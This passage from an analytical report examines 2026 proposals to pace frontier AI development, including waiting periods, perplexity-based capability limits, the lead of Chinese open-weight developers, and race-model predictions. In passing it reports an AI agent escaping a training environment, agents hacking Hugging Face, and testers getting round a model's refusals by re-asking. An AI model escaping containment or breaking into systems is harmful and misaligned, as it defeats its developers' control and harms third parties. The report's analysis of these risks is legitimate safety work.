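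Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because they are measuring different things. Anthropic may lose six weeks against its competitors while the world gains two or three days. That is a poor trade if the purpose is to gain time. But Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve its security and alignment before training, and six weeks of that work could be worth more than the delay itself.

The waiting period does better in the simulation. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate delays to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. Their results are in the last column of the table, and Lifland's are in the other two.

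| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days, or 60–90 days in Lifland's estimates | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

A wait can delay superintelligence by more than its own length because it applies again to each new model. The extra delay is small because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. These figures are probably too high for the rules Amodei proposed. Lifland assumed that the 60–90 day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's legal version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The 14-day estimates also assume that the wait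 stays in force throughout the acceleration, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposals would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. Häggström (2026) was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and after reading the new essay he changed the lower speed to 85 km/h.

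Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), so investors did not seem to mind the sacrifice. Share prices move for many reasons, but they would normally fall if investors expected a large loss of business.

### OpenAI's proposal to cap capability

The same day, OpenAI proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Altman and Greg Brockman based the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the belief that AI should empower people as much as possible and leave them in control. They saw this belief as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build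 superintelligence than give up human control, a commitment that "every frontier lab should be willing to make" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

The proposal was for shared rules, so that cautious companies would not fall behind. In September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". But the proposal did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that crossed the limit.

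For a yardstick, they chose perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested on 22 November. A model reads text it has never seen and, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of one). If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of p, its loss at that step is −ln p, so a confident correct guess costs little and a confident wrong one costs a lot. The average over the whole text is the model's loss, L, and

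perplexity = e^L

Under a plan from Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, companies would not cross a first limit until they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code, or a perplexity of 2.7, which is equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens at each step. Models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

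Publishing these figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress. Pachocki acknowledged this but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the drawback, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One reader quoted there thought perplexity was a better guide than computing power because developers are getting much more out of the same amount of computing.

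### Anthropic's figures and objections

Twelve days after Pachocki's essay, Anthropic published its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that he was "responding in kind" and was eager to work on shared measures. He also gave three reasons why loss alone would make a poor limit.

The first is that it misses reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the figures, which compare the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on an index of overall capability that Anthropic uses:

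| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A model's loss is not a reliable measure of its intelligence, although a lower loss is supposed to mean a more intelligent model. If developers had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was clearly more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

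Kaplan's second objection was that a company can change its score by altering its training data or the format of the test. His third was that a limit on loss alone would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". He preferred to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wanted to involve embedded evaluators, while neither of OpenAI's essays named an outside verifier.

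These are good arguments against a limit based only on loss, but by Kaplan's own account Pachocki had suggested using "loss and other measurements". The two companies are closer than they appear in the exchange, and disagree mostly about how much a limit should depend on loss.

A more basic obstacle is that each company measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI isn't comparable to a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic. Outsiders can compare how fast the two loss curves fall, but not their levels. An evaluator with access to both companies could test all their models on the same hidden text, measuring loss per character because each company splits text into tokens differently. This would produce comparable scores, which would also show which company was ahead.

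In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 7 December, Pachocki still supported a limit, saying "We must establish a stopping point".

### How far each proposal got

| Subject | What someone proposed | What one company did alone | What a rival then matched | What developers agreed jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing or slowing development | Anthropic, June: a verified pause mechanism; Amodei, September: limits on the rate of progress | OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September; Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks | Nothing known | Nothing |
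| Embedded evaluators | Amodei, September: at every frontier developer | Anthropic admitted METR in October | OpenAI made agreements with four organisations in November | The September accord requires an outside auditor or evaluator, but not employee-like access |
| Waiting before using a new model for research | Amodei, November: 60–90 days, by law | Anthropic: 14 days, as an experiment | Nothing known | Nothing |
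| Capability limits | OpenAI, November: shared limits, measured partly by perplexity | OpenAI published its loss figures | Anthropic published its loss curve, with objections | Nothing |
| Industry standards body | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic: a Standards Authority for Frontier AI | — | — | A plan, with no sign of operation by early December |

Rivals matched each other on openness, but not on anything that would slow development. Openness is easier to offer, and a company can quickly see whether its rival has reciprocated. OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's delay were only days old in early December, so a matching delay could still come. However, Anthropic did not make its delay conditional on a matching one, so a rival would lose nothing by ignoring it.

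### The critics

Some critics think the companies shouldn't design their own restraints. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but argued that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest can't be aligned. He pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. He also rejected the comparison between METR and the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, because bank supervisors have government penalties behind them.

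Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR was too small to act as a meaningful check on Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argued that an accountant with similar ties to a client's employees might have to decline the audit.

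Anthropic has addressed some of these criticisms. It says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, and METR can now publish without Anthropic's approval. In November, Amodei asked for a law that would require embedded evaluators and let the government block dangerous models. This would supply the penalties Karpf found missing. Until such a law passes, a company can end the arrangement when it likes, as Karpf says, and the friendships that worried Gyges would remain even with the law.

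David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", the same charge he had made in September, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic's training delay partly meets his earlier dare to slow down without waiting for the government. Two details of the plan count against the charge of capture. Amodei wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). A company seeking regulatory capture would usually ask for the opposite on both. Still, a company of Anthropic's size can afford licensed testing and resident evaluators more easily than a newcomer can, so the plan could entrench the leaders even if nobody intends it to.

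The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised the broadest criticism. Its statement of 18 November called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitment to pause.

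Amodei's second essay, published twelve days later, effectively replies. He argues that a leading company can pull the others towards better practices, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead to do so. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company that is behind can still influence the others to some extent. Mowshowitz argues from the second concession that if Anthropic can improve the industry from second place, it has less reason to race for first.

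Lifland objects that the plan is too small. He supports compulsory evaluators and would like a longer waiting period, but he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate from there. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", which is noticeably less supportive than Anthropic's position in June, when it wanted the world to have that option.

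## Developers outside the leading group

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to slow down, other developers could carry on and catch up, so the size of their lead would limit how long the three could slow down.

### How far behind the followers are

The developers closest behind the leading group are mostly Chinese, and many release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with a "rotating cast of dozens" in China.

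Epoch AI estimated the gap between open-weight models and the best models of any kind for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, it took the best open-weight model available each day and found the last date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. This test is lenient, because the open-weight model had to score higher in only 5% of resamplings of the data. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the gap grew to six months.

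Even that estimate may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post covering 17 benchmarks, put the gap at 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones.

Two government bodies have made their own estimates. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares overall capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results.

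| Source | Date | Models and skill | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Best open-weight models, overall | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | Model released June 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 |
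| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 |

The best current estimate of the gap is therefore six or seven months, though the newest figures cover only particular skills. The estimate is a fair guide to Chinese models in general, because China's proprietary models are not clearly better than its open ones. In Epoch AI's spring data, Alibaba's proprietary Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly below Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) suggests that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

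A single launch can make the American lead seem to vanish even when the new model still trails in some capabilities. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had overtaken Claude Opus 4.8, a recent Anthropic flagship, in one popular ranking of text models. Six days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

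### How long the leaders could wait

Suppose the leaders are G months ahead and stop improving their models for D months. If the followers move at a fraction f of their usual speed in the meantime, the lead that remains is

G − f·D

If developers with a six-month lead delay for three months, followers that keep their usual pace (f = 1) cut the lead to three months. If the followers slow to half speed because they have less to learn from the leaders, the lead falls to 4.5 months. The leaders don't regain the lost months by resuming at their old speed, so a second three-month delay would eliminate the lead if followers kept their usual pace.

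If the leaders are G months ahead and followers keep a fraction f of their current pace, the leaders can delay for at most G/f months without falling behind. With a six-month lead, that is six months if followers keep their full pace. Amodei hoped in September for an extra year or two. Followers would have to slow to half their current pace to allow one year, and to a quarter of it to allow two.

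The AI Futures Project argues that pacing only American companies would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *America First* reaches a similar conclusion to the AI Futures Project's from one researcher's estimate of how Chinese developers keep up, but treats that estimate as rough.

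However, followers might not slow down soon enough to matter in a short delay. When the leaders stop, a developer six months behind still has six months of their released work to learn from. Dependence on the leaders would make it hard for followers to overtake them, but it might not stop followers from catching up.

It also matters what the leaders delay. They could hold back releases while continuing to improve their models internally, which gives followers less to copy without giving up any of the lead. With the same six-month lead and three-month delay:

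| What the leaders stop | Lead left if followers keep their pace | Lead left if followers move at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Improving their models | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| Releasing new models only | 6 months | 7.5 months |

Holding back releases does not prevent accidents inside a developer, such as the escape that led to the Hugging Face breach. It can also reduce the time defenders have to prepare. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. If the leaders withhold a model from everyone for three months and the followers catch up on schedule, defenders get three months with it instead of six. Giving defenders access first, as Anthropic and Google did in 2026, avoids this loss. Preparation is already urgent, since Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox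 security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

### What DeepSeek changed

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. Within about a week, it set off a fall in American technology stocks that Gul puts at $1 trillion.

The leading developers responded to DeepSeek's R1 by talking about speed. Altman called the model impressive and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". In an essay quoted by ChinaTalk, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He told the newsletter that one Chinese company had now joined the three to five American companies that could make models at or near the frontier. In March, OpenAI told the White House that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

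President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

DeepSeek caused only part of this. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day R1 came out, before most politicians had heard of it. Three months earlier, Anthropic had given itself permission to lower safeguards in response to a careless rival. But R1 did make it much harder to argue that an agreement among American companies would cover everyone near the frontier.

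Since then Anthropic has argued both for staying ahead of China and for being able to slow down. In May 2026, it wrote that democracies must lead in AI and that their advantage in computing power makes this possible. It cited an analysis estimating Huawei's total computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. A month later the company called for a way to pause AI development worldwide. A longer lead would leave more time for a pause, but the two positions may be harder to reconcile in a negotiation, since Beijing has little reason to join a pact that would keep its companies in second place.

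### Developers that joined some arrangements

Several companies near the frontier have also been selective about what they sign.

| Developer | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Frontier Model Forum | EU code of practice, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | No | Yes | No | Safety chapter only | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
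| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Meta has accepted every joint pledge that did not involve a regulator, but in July 2025 it refused to sign the European code, the only joint text that a regulator would use. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to show regulators its compliance in another way.

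xAI's objection was narrower. It supported the code's chapter on safety and security, but called the copyright provisions an overreach and said other parts would harm innovation. This suggests that a safety agreement attracts more signatures when it deals only with safety.

Mistral accepted the whole European code, although it had missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework. Amazon joined everything in the table except the 2026 accord, which Microsoft did not sign either.

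The Seoul commitments are the only arrangement that all four companies joined, and none of the joint pledges included DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models has a similar gap, covering certain closed models but not open-source ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### China's own commitments

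In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a state-backed industry body. They included Z.ai, which had also signed at Seoul, as well as Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models for severe risks, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can do, and support research on frontier safety.

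The Chinese signatories' commitments on testing and openness resemble those that companies made at the Seoul summit. But the Chinese signatories did not have to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and they did not promise to stop if safeguards failed. Chinese law already required public chatbots to pass a security assessment, mostly concerned with content, so some of the testing would have happened anyway.

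There is little evidence that these developers have followed through on their commitments. DeepSeek published safety tests of R1 in the journal Nature in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model. By June 2026, neither Z.ai nor Alibaba had published a safety framework.

Outside testers found weak safeguards. CAISI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, although it seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times. The companies had promised to test their models, not to reach a particular standard, so these results don't prove that either broke its word. Stricter training would have a limited effect on open-weight models, since people who download them can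 often remove the safeguards.

### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each government published afterwards. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. It also announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used almost the same words, but wrote "AI" instead of "super intelligence".

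Neither passage defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one, or limits what either country may build. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Beijing later called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune (*China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

The channel could still be useful. If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese bank, officials could explain that it was an accident before Beijing treated it as an attack. But an emergency channel gives neither side a way to know whether the other is slowing down.

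During the visit, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), but neither government included that principle in its passage on the dialogue. When Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their published accounts.

### Pointless, or a first step

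Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argued that a slowdown by leading American developers would mainly help their rivals. An analysis of Anthropic's June proposal published by Fudan University concluded that a slowdown could last only if developers in both the United States and China took part on the same terms.

The AI Futures Project would start with American rules and then try to extend them abroad. To illustrate, it supposes that AI development at full speed carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and that American rules could cut this to around 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. Because the remaining risk would still be enormous, the group wants an international agreement as early as possible. IFP, a think tank, recommends using the US–China dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways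 of verifying compliance.

The leading developers are far enough ahead that a pact among them could allow a pause of two or three months to fix a known problem, even if no Chinese developer joined. It could not safely allow the year or two that Amodei wanted unless the followers slowed down sharply or agreed to take part. A short pact might make wider participation easier by giving inspectors practice and showing Beijing that American companies will accept limits, though nobody has tested this.

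The AI Futures Project also suggests adjusting the American limit to China's behaviour, tightening it if China adopts similar rules and relaxing it if China speeds up. Some developers have written this kind of condition into their own policies, but here it would apply to a whole country. Each government would need to know what the other's companies were doing in their data centers, and the incident channel doesn't provide that information.

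## How well race models fit what developers did

Race models predict how careful developers will be from the size of the leader's advantage, the number of rivals and how much each developer minds losing. Checking those predictions first requires matching the models' terms to things outsiders can observe.

### What outsiders can measure

The lead is the easiest term to measure, because outsiders can compare release dates and test scores and express the gap in months. But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a lead matters only relative to how long full precautions would take. If they would take six months, a three-month lead counts as 0.5 on the model's scale, and a leader with the maximum enmity of 1 would choose a safety level of 0.5. If they would take a year, the same leader would choose a safety level of only 0.25. Nobody knows how long full precautions for a frontier model would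 take, so a lead in months isn't enough to calculate the safety level the model predicts, although the model still predicts more safety with a longer lead.

The safety level is the probability that the winner's AI causes no disaster, and a few years without a disaster are not enough to estimate it. Researchers therefore have to use substitutes, such as testing time, the share of computing power that goes to safety research, and the quality of company policies. Gan assumes a safety share of 5%. Company policies are public, but *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that it is often unclear whether companies follow them.

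There is no public measure of enmity, though a questionnaire could in principle provide one if executives answered honestly. In the model, winning with a risk of disaster r is worth 1 − r, and a rival's perfectly safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. So an executive who would accept a risk of up to 20% to avoid losing to a perfectly safe rival has an enmity of 0.2.

### People and AI models playing races

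Experiments avoid these problems, because the designer sets the prize and the risk and can count every unsafe choice. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and matched them in pairs, each person playing a company. In every round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front won 100 points but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

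The main analysis covered 338 players. The results did not support either of Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions: that people would be more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that people who avoided risk in a separate gambling task would also avoid it in the race. In analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, the opponent's behaviour mattered more. When a player was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by more than 80%. When both had just chosen Safe, being a step ahead lowered those odds by about a quarter.

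The effect of falling behind is less well supported than the paper's title suggests. It was barely statistically significant and lost significance when the analysis ignored players' first moves. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate had the opposite sign. The rules also encouraged players who were behind to take risks, because only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, whereas a real developer can cause a disaster while in second place.

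*Humans Are More Diverse* compares these players with AI models in the same game. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the AI models ranged from 17% (GPT-5-nano) to 83% (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). Telling a model to play a cautious or a reckless executive changed its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, so simulations like these may reflect their prompts more than how companies behave. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but only 22% of questions about how a move changed the state of the race.

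Role-play exercises lack experimental control, but they let players bargain and deceive each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, divided into teams that represented governments and technology companies. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so.

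Company teams often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it in their own research. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it. In a few games, the parties agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated.

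These findings rest on the memories of three people who designed the game, ran it and decided what players' moves achieved. They filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. The game also ends soon after the most advanced AI arrives, so a team that cheats late risks little retaliation. Real developers have held models back, though none has yet faced the choice that ended these games.

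### Five predictions against the record

| Prediction | Verdict | What data would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| A narrower lead lowers safety effort | Weakly supported | Dates of safety tests at several developers, in periods when the lead grew as well as when it shrank |
| More competitors raise risk | Untestable so far | Experiments that change the number of rivals and nothing else |
| Greater hostility raises risk | Untestable so far | Executives' answers about the risks they would take to win; experiments that pay losers different shares of the prize |
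| Knowing rivals' progress raises risk | Weakly supported for speed, untestable so far for safety | Experiments that hide the score from some players; testing records before and after a rival's announcement |
| Restraint needs quick detection of cheating | Weakly supported | Two equally costly joint limits, one that rivals can check at once and one that they can't |

The record doesn't clearly contradict any of the five predictions, but this is weak evidence for them because such loosely measured terms make them hard to contradict.

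**A narrower lead.** OpenAI's testing times fit this prediction. They fell from about six months for GPT-4 to less than a week for some testers of o3 in 2025, when more rivals were close. Better tools explain part of the change. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation: an organisation breaks a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and the breach becomes the new norm. For example, before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had seen booster rocket seals erode on earlier flights, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve.

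If developers shorten testing because their lead is narrow, they should test longer when they pull ahead, whereas if drift is the cause, testing should stay short until something goes wrong. OpenAI added several weeks of safety work to GPT-6 Astra after its agents hacked Hugging Face, while Anthropic was still a close competitor. That fits drift better, and it also fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms can sustain restraint once the danger to their own profits is large enough.

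The two explanations overlap, however. Barkett and colleagues count pressure to produce among the causes of drift, and they trace the design flaws of Boeing's 737 MAX to competition from Airbus. Because they chose three well-documented disasters, their cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster.

**More competitors.** The effect of new competitors on risk is hard to isolate because there is no second history of frontier AI to compare with. New competitors arrived after 2023, but AI models also became far more capable, which would have raised the risk even with a single developer. DeepSeek's arrival in January 2025 is the closest thing to a natural experiment. OpenAI responded by promising faster releases, as race models would predict, but it had already shortened its testing in 2024.

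*Humans Are More Diverse* includes 180 simulated races with three, four or five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players, and adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions. The experiment with people always used two players.

In the model, greater enmity makes developers more reckless, and enmity includes fear of ruin as well as dislike. OpenAI and Anthropic should therefore be more reckless than Google and Meta, which have other large businesses to fall back on. The Future of Life Institute's safety grades suggest otherwise, with Anthropic first and Meta well behind both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This may be because OpenAI and Anthropic began with safety as a stated purpose and attracted staff who cared about it. Open quarrels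 don't reliably predict less cooperation on safety either, since Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude shortly before the two companies published their tests of each other's models.

News of a rival's progress seems to make developers hurry. OpenAI reportedly brought forward the release of GPT-5.2 after Google released Gemini 3, though OpenAI disputed that the rivalry explained the timing. In the game Intelligence Rising, technology companies almost always raced when all research was public. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had no matched set of games with secret research for comparison, so players may race regardless of what they know about their rivals. Teams that worked in secret also often became targets for spies.

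What developers learn about each other also matters. A test score shows how far ahead a rival is without helping anyone catch up. Gan considers the opposite extreme, in which every company immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. No company can then get ahead, and each one's research increases the danger to all of them, itself included. In the model, the companies slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Gan acknowledges that real publication is slower and partial, and that it also helps foreign rivals. When DeepSeek released R1 openly, the leading companies talked of speeding up, but they kept their own methods secret.

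**Quick detection.** Developers mostly kept promises that rivals could check, such as publishing a framework, but weakened promises to pause. Promises that are easy to check also tend to demand little of developers, which may explain the pattern equally well. A joint delay of public releases would separate the two explanations, because it would demand a lot and rivals would notice a breach the same day. No developers are known to have agreed to one, so quick detection is evidently not enough to produce an agreement, although fear of antitrust law could also have discouraged such a deal.

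The cheating in Intelligence Rising adds little, because the facilitators themselves made cheating harder when players had put more effort into verification.

### The race to the top

Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but argues that a race to the top can counteract it. Other companies can adopt safety techniques Anthropic publishes and match its practices to win over recruits, customers and the media. If the race to the top is strong, good practices should spread before any government requires them and improve as they spread.

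Safety frameworks began to spread before any law required them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, Anthropic piloted it that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have been copying METR's idea rather than Anthropic's example. The British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies ahead of the Bletchley summit. Later adopters had stronger outside reasons to introduce frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the companies with frameworks announced them in 2025, the year of the Seoul deadline and the EU's first legal duties for frontier developers.

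The contents of the frameworks spread less well. METR found that all twelve covered safeguards for released models, but only eight set conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice for every criterion would have scored 54%.

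That gap would be smaller if companies readily copied each other's best ideas. The gap was widest in governance, where companies could also have copied older industries. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive in charge of risk, while no other company scored above 25% and most scored zero. Appointing one person is cheap for a company that spends billions on computing, so a race to the top should have spread this practice quickly. The scores cover only written commitments, and some companies may do more than they write down.

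Imitation can also spread weaker rules. Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each gave itself permission to lower safeguards if rivals were careless. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry. As with the frameworks themselves, the dates can't prove that the companies copied one another.

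Other practices spread in different ways:

- **System cards** grew out of model cards, which researchers at Google and elsewhere proposed in 2018. Developers had commercial reasons to publish them, but some were late with them in 2025, and California has since made such reports compulsory.
- **Bug bounties**, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, came from the software industry. The first seven White House signatories did far better on this commitment than the eight that signed two months later, and the pledge alone can't explain that difference. Large companies such as Google and Microsoft already ran bounties for ordinary software and could extend them to AI.
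- **Outside testing** spread partly through agreements with governments. OpenAI's promise to admit embedded evaluators, days after Anthropic's, is the clearest case of one developer matching another on something that costs it some secrecy, though the White House was also about to ask for outside auditors.

Amodei's account of hiring is plausible, but no independent study appears to have tested it. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, so the company could compare the dates when recruits told rivals about a practice with the dates when those rivals adopted it. A fair test would also count the practices that rivals ignored.

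Other evidence on staff pressure is mixed. More than a thousand employees of AI companies called for pacing in July 2026, but according to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, so the petition is weak evidence that staff pushed an unwilling employer. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who left frontier developers and publicly complained that products came first. Several left OpenAI in 2024, yet by the next spring people who tested its models reported having less time for testing.

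Imitation probably explains some of the early frameworks and OpenAI's quick promise on evaluators. Deadlines and laws explain more of what came later. Competition could also push companies to improve what they publish while shortening their testing.

### What the models leave out

Most race models treat a developer as one decision-maker pursuing a fixed prize, but real developers also have to keep their investors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that many AI companies are losing money so fast that trying to survive probably adds to competitive pressure. A company that will run out of cash within a year unless it has a successful launch has little reason to worry about a disaster five years away. The article suggests compulsory insurance, so that insurers would require minimum precautions. However, investors don't always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose after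 it announced its training delay.

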